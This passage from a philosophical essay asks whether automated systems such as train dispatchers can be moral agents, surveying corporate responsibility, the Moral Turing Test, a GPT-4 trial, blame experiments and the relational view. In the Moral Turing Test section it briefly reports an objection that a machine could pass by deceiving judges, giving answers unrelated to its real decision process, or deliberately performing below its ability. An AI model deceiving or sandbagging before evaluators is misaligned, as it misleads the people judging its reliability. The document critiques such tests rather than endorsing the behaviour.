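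Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for machines that can deliberate about morality but cannot be responsible. A very capable automated dispatcher might fit this description. The organisation using it would then have reason to consider its moral arguments, but not to shift blame onto it.

### Whether corporate agency hides individuals

Manuel Velasquez argued against French that actions originate in a corporation's members, never in the corporation itself. The corporation shapes and carries out its members' intentions. As Fourie explains, Velasquez later added that people's intentions literally exist in their conscious minds, while anyone who attributes intentions to a company is only treating it *as if* it had them. On this view, the safety board has no judgement of its own, and the decision came from Amir, Beth and Carl, who each intended to follow the procedure.

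List could reply that intending to follow a procedure is different from intending its result, especially when all three members think the result is wrong. Velasquez's account is more plausible for an ordinary decision that a manager makes and her staff carry out. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) also contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's research, of how individuals synchronise their intentions. This account seems to fit a driver and a signaller who cooperate to get a train through a junction. It fits the three-fault vote less well, because no member has the intention that they would all need to share.

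There is also a moral objection. Shortly after the Second World War, H. D. Lewis argued that respect for individuals requires accepting that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Garrett (1989) examines French and Patricia Werhane's claim that a corporation's moral responsibility sometimes cannot be redistributed to the individuals involved, even in principle. If the claim is true, critics can be outraged at what a company did while its defenders insist that each manager is innocent, and a manager who had ignored warnings about a train's brakes could use the claim to escape blame.

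Those who believe in corporate responsibility can still hold the manager responsible. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defends the view that organised groups can bear responsibility over and above that of their members. The company's responsibility does not have to reduce anyone else's. In his later article, List says members can be responsible if they knowingly carried out the group's action, authorised it or designed the structure that produced it. The manager would be responsible for approving the trains' return to service, and the company for a culture in which managers routinely approved trains without reading the warnings.

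List uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people, to show the problem with considering only individuals. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap. He accepts that the company must also have the capacities of a moral agent, since a hurricane is not responsible for harm just because nobody else is.

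Penalties can still miss the people who deserve them. A fine on a publicly owned railway may come out of fares or taxes, while the managers who made the decision have moved to other jobs. List mentions a referee's suggestion that professional rules could bar people guilty of misconduct from practising again. But blaming only individuals risks overlooking the company's part, which was large in the BHP runaway.

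## Whether behavioural tests or public judgement can settle the question

An operator could try to find out whether its automated dispatcher is a moral agent without settling the philosophical disputes, either by comparing the dispatcher's behaviour with a person's or by asking the public. Researchers have tried both methods, though mostly with chatbots and imaginary robots.

### The Moral Turing Test

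In a standard Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a moral version, limited to conversation about morality, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). They thought this might avoid disagreements about ethical theory. For example, a judge can ask whether a controller should hold the last train for a late connection without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

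They foresaw that some people would care more about what a machine does than how well it talks, so they suggested that judges could instead read anonymous descriptions of what the person and the machine had done. They also foresaw that judges might recognise the machine because it behaved better than the person. In their *comparative* test, judges say which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they do not pick it more often than the person.

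Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of decisions, one in each pair by an automated dispatcher and one by a human. They think the machine's decision is worse in 40 pairs and the human's in 60, so the machine passes. It would still pass if 39 of those 40 decisions were slightly unfair delays and the other sent a train into a burning tunnel, because the test doesn't measure how bad each decision was.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that imitation is the wrong target. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, or by giving plausible answers that have nothing to do with how it makes decisions. It might also have to perform worse than it could. For example, a train whose infrared camera could detect a person through fog would have to drive as if it couldn't, or the judges would know there was no human driver. The comparative test solves only this last problem.

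Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, in which designers make a system's reasoning open to inspection and show in advance that it reliably leads to acceptable behaviour. Railways already verify interlockings in a similar way. Verification would show an operator whether it could rely on the dispatcher, but not that the dispatcher was a moral agent, since even a fully verified interlocking isn't one.

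*Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* makes the related objection that morality is mainly about actions, so skill in talking about them matters little. Having judges read descriptions of actions would avoid this problem, but the judges would still not know the reasons behind the actions.

The test still has defenders, including Bohn, who argues for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and has since replied to a critic, Diane Proudfoot. A defender can point out that railways judge people on similar evidence when they hire dispatchers after an interview and some supervised shifts. But the hiring manager already knows that the applicant is a moral agent, as nearly every adult is, and only has to find out whether she is a good one.

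### GPT-4 takes the test

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues reported what they believed was the first systematic trial of both versions. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

They started with ten short descriptions of misconduct, ranging from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students on an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or was not wrong, and raters picked the best explanation for each. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answers. They then asked American adults to compare the ten pairs of explanations without knowing that a computer had written any, and included 286 participants in the analysis. Only seven participants guessed that some of the explanations were not by humans.

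Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the human ones, but no more compassionate. The preference was widespread but modest. Across ten pairs, the median participant favoured the computer three more times than the human for intelligence, but only one more time for virtue.

The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked participants which one. Between 58% and 82% answered correctly, depending on the act. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Its answers averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the other answers, and 70% of participants said they had noticed a difference in length.

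This is weak evidence of moral agency. The participants read one paragraph per act, could not ask a follow-up question, and compared the computer's answers with those of beginners in philosophy. Eyal Aharoni himself told PsyPost that chatbots resemble a psychopathic personality, because they are articulate but lack the "emotional checks and balances that make us moral agents". If he is right that moral agency requires emotion, comparing written answers could not establish that a machine is a moral agent.

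In a similar comparison with 230 people, participants also preferred the language models' moral assessments, but they were less likely to agree with an assessment if they believed a machine had written it. Passengers might therefore be less likely to accept an automated dispatcher's explanation of a delay if it is signed by the dispatcher rather than a manager.

### Dilemmas as examination questions

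Many tests of machine ethics use dilemmas, on which people disagree, rather than cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether armed robbery is wrong. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using dilemmas as tests is a category mistake.

A machine-learning benchmark is a set of data and a measure of how well a program performs on it. In image recognition, the data are pictures with known correct labels, and the score is the percentage that the program labels correctly. Moral dilemmas have no known correct answers, so researchers have used surveys instead. In the best-known survey, the Moral Machine Experiment, visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected nearly 40 million data points, and some of the same researchers soon proposed using them to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote. LaCroix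 objects that doing well on such a benchmark shows only that a program agrees with average opinion.

Philosophers use dilemmas differently. They vary a case until people's intuitions change and then look for an explanation of the change, as Foot does when she compares the tram driver with the judge. LaCroix thinks such an example supports only the conditional conclusion that if people have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them.

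Suppose a supplier claims that its control system is ethical because, in the junction case, it sends the train towards the child, as 55% of people in a survey would. If only 45% choose this in the following year's survey, the system will fail the test, although neither the software nor the junction has changed.

LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer by design is stronger than the argument needs. Foot thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man, and she may have been right. Dilemmas are unsuitable as a test until someone establishes the right answer independently of the survey. LaCroix accepts that they could validate machines if philosophers had shown one moral theory to be correct. LaCroix also considers the reply that there are no moral facts, in which case social acceptability is the best standard available. If so, a supplier should advertise its system as socially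 acceptable rather than ethical.

Dilemmas also skip the part of the task that is most likely to go wrong, which is classifying what is ahead. A test question that begins "five workers are on one track" already includes the classification. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. LaCroix recounts that the car's software had alternately classified her as a vehicle, a person and another object.

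An operator would learn more from easy cases. If there are five workers on one track and nobody on the other, every plausible moral theory favours the empty track, so a system that sent a train towards the workers would clearly have failed. Testers could then change one fact at a time to find out whether the system responds to moral reasons.

In a survey on robot ethics, some respondents objected that a version of the dilemma involving an autonomous train had nothing to do with robot ethics, and others chose the neutral answer to avoid the dilemma.

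### Blaming a robot in a mine

Psychologists have used the same dilemma to study people instead of machines. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare people's moral judgements about humans and robots. It set the story in a coal mine, a version that Scheutz and Malle thought people would find easier to imagine than the usual one.

In the story, a repairman or an advanced repair robot is inspecting a switch when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill them unless the repairman or robot diverts it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner who is wearing a headset and cannot hear it. Participants said whether diverting the train was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had done and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

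In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner more than they expected the human to, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports a similar difference in blame in three further studies.

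Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared the United States and Japan. They first gave the story to 548 people in Japan, then ran a second experiment in both countries with a more disturbing version, in which saving the four miners means opening a chute that drops another miner to his death. The table shows the share of participants who thought intervening was permissible, and includes a reanalysis of data from the original American study.

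| Participants and version | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| United States, original study, side rail | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Japan, side rail | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| United States, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% |

Japanese participants were more willing to let the robot intervene in both versions. The two American differences were small enough to be due to chance, which weakens the original claim that people hold robots to a different norm.

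The evidence for a difference in blame is stronger. When the chute stayed shut, participants across both countries gave the robot an average blame score of 23.7 and the human 14.3. When it opened, the scores were almost equal, at 42.4 and 41.2. The extra blame for the robot's inaction was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, but Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants that found the same pattern on average.

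*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes a later experiment with a different pattern. Participants rated an AI as less moral than a human (53 versus 62), whether or not it intervened, but they did not judge its choice to be less permissible or more wrong.

### What the blame ratings show

Some participants rejected the question about the robot, writing, for example, that it was just a machine or that its programmers were to blame. About 25% of the Americans and about 19% of the Japanese in the chute experiment did this, compared with an average of 32% in earlier American studies. Komatsu and colleagues excluded these people before calculating average blame, so the averages show how much blame a robot receives only from people who are willing to judge it.

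The wording of the story may also have encouraged blame. The robot "recognizes" that the miners will die, "must decide" what to do and then "decides". So participants were judging a robot described as already having some of the capacities philosophers disagree about. Their answers are evidence of how people would judge such a robot, but cannot show that any actual robot recognises anything.

The ratings also don't seem to measure how much of a moral agent people think the robot is. If they did, people would have to see the robot that failed to act as more of a moral agent than the repairman who did the same. Komatsu and colleagues suggest instead that people can easily imagine why a man might hesitate to kill someone but find this harder with a robot. The cultural difference is another problem for the view that public opinion could settle the matter, because the same robot would then be more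 clearly a moral agent in Japan than in the United States.

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies to identify what leads people to treat machines as moral agents. It found that perceived moral agency may depend on a machine's appearance and behaviour, the age and culture of the person judging it, and the setting, such as a military or high-stakes one. It concluded that people attribute a "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency to machines. Because researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency, the review relies partly on indirect signs such as blame. These signs can mislead, since a person who blames a ticket machine for keeping their money may not think it did anything morally wrong.

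*It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind. In the study, 180 people judged scenarios based on real incidents, such as an AI system giving high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. The finding suggests that most people share the philosophers' view that blame and mental states are connected, but it does not show which machines have mental states.

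*The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants attributed more "negative moral agency", roughly a capacity to do wrong, to an assistant that had done something immoral than to one that had acted neutrally. The increase was larger for a chatbot than for a human. But one bad act is poor evidence of a lasting capacity. Participants also judged AI systems in general by the behaviour of one, so a collision on one driverless line might change how people see trains elsewhere that run on different software.

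Aharoni and colleagues asked participants to answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was only 2.28 for how likely a computer was ever to become conscious, but 3.52 for how far AI systems should be responsible for the information they share. The participants may think, as Semler does, that responsibility does not require consciousness, or they may have meant only that somebody should correct a chatbot that gives bad advice.

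### The relational view

These objections assume there is a fact about the machine that the public could get wrong. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel question this assumption. They hold that a thing's moral standing depends on how people relate to it, not on properties hidden inside it. Most of their work concerns what people owe to robots, but Coeckelbergh has also applied the idea to moral agency and responsibility.

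Critics such as Gunkel start from problems with the usual way of deciding which beings matter morally, which is to choose a property such as consciousness and find out which beings have it. Philosophers disagree about which property matters and how to define it, and nobody can observe it directly in anyone else. People don't ordinarily decide this way either. A family may mourn its dog and eat a pig without having compared the two animals' minds. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when one person comes face to face with another. In Gunkel's view, people first respond to something as a being that matters, and only afterwards attribute to it the properties that would justify their response.

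Suppose train drivers have worked with an automated dispatcher for ten years. They argue with it, accept its apologies and resent it when it seems to favour one depot. On the relational view, this gives the dispatcher a place in the railway's moral life that an interlocking does not have, even if engineers have found no belief or feeling in its software.

One objection is that people can relate to others in ways that are badly wrong. Slave owners treated enslaved people as property, even though those people had full moral standing. People can also be misled by appearances. If an employee had secretly written all the dispatcher's apologies, the drivers would have been wrong about whom they were dealing with.

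Defenders of the relational view reply that looking for properties such as reason did not protect enslaved people either, since slave owners claimed that enslaved people lacked it. The view also does not imply that every existing relation is good. People can criticise a relation from within, often because they have come to know the people it excludes. Coeckelbergh could say of the hidden employee that nobody ever has full access to what lies behind appearances, and that discovering the employee is a new experience that changes the relation.

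This last reply does not fit how the drivers would probably react. They would redirect their resentment to the employee and think they had been mistaken all along, not just that their relationship with the dispatcher had changed. They would expect their relationships to reflect who had made the decisions.

The relational view is also more plausible for moral patients than for moral agents. People may be able to give a robot moral consideration by deciding to treat it well, but deciding to treat it as an agent would not give it the ability to recognise that a track worker is in danger.

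### A train without a face

People's moral judgements of a machine may depend on how it looks. Malle and Scheutz showed participants pictures of different robots and found that people blamed a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. A train looks less human than either kind of robot, so these findings suggest that people would not judge it as they judge a driver.

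These experiments may not apply to a railway. When Komatsu and colleagues showed participants pictures of six robots and asked which they had imagined, every Japanese participant and 90% of the Americans chose one. A railway control system is spread across equipment cabinets, trackside devices and a control centre, so it is hard to say what people would picture when judging it.

A conventional train also lacks the conversational cues that make people see a mind in a chatbot. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists emotional expressions, personal viewpoints and displays of confidence. A passenger whose train brakes for a child feels the jolt but sees no sign of fear or relief. She would probably thank the engineers, or blame the company if the train hit the child.

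In *The Turing triage test*, Sparrow proposes that a machine has moral standing comparable to a human's if a life-or-death choice between two people would remain a moral dilemma when the machine replaced one of them. Suppose a control centre is on fire, and a rescuer can carry out either an unconscious signaller or the only copy of the automated dispatcher. The dispatcher passes if it could sometimes be reasonable to save it instead of the signaller. Sparrow argues that machines cannot pass until they have bodies and faces about as expressive as human ones, because responses such as grief and remorse are central to the idea of a person. The test concerns whether a machine can be wronged, so it does not directly settle whether a machine can be a moral agent.

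Because appearance affects public judgement, operators can easily influence it. A company could have a train say in a warm voice, after an emergency stop, "I was so frightened for that little boy." Passengers would probably see the train as more of a moral agent, although its brakes and software would be the same. They might not see an automated dispatcher as a moral agent at all if it communicated only by changing signals, even if it met every philosophical criterion.
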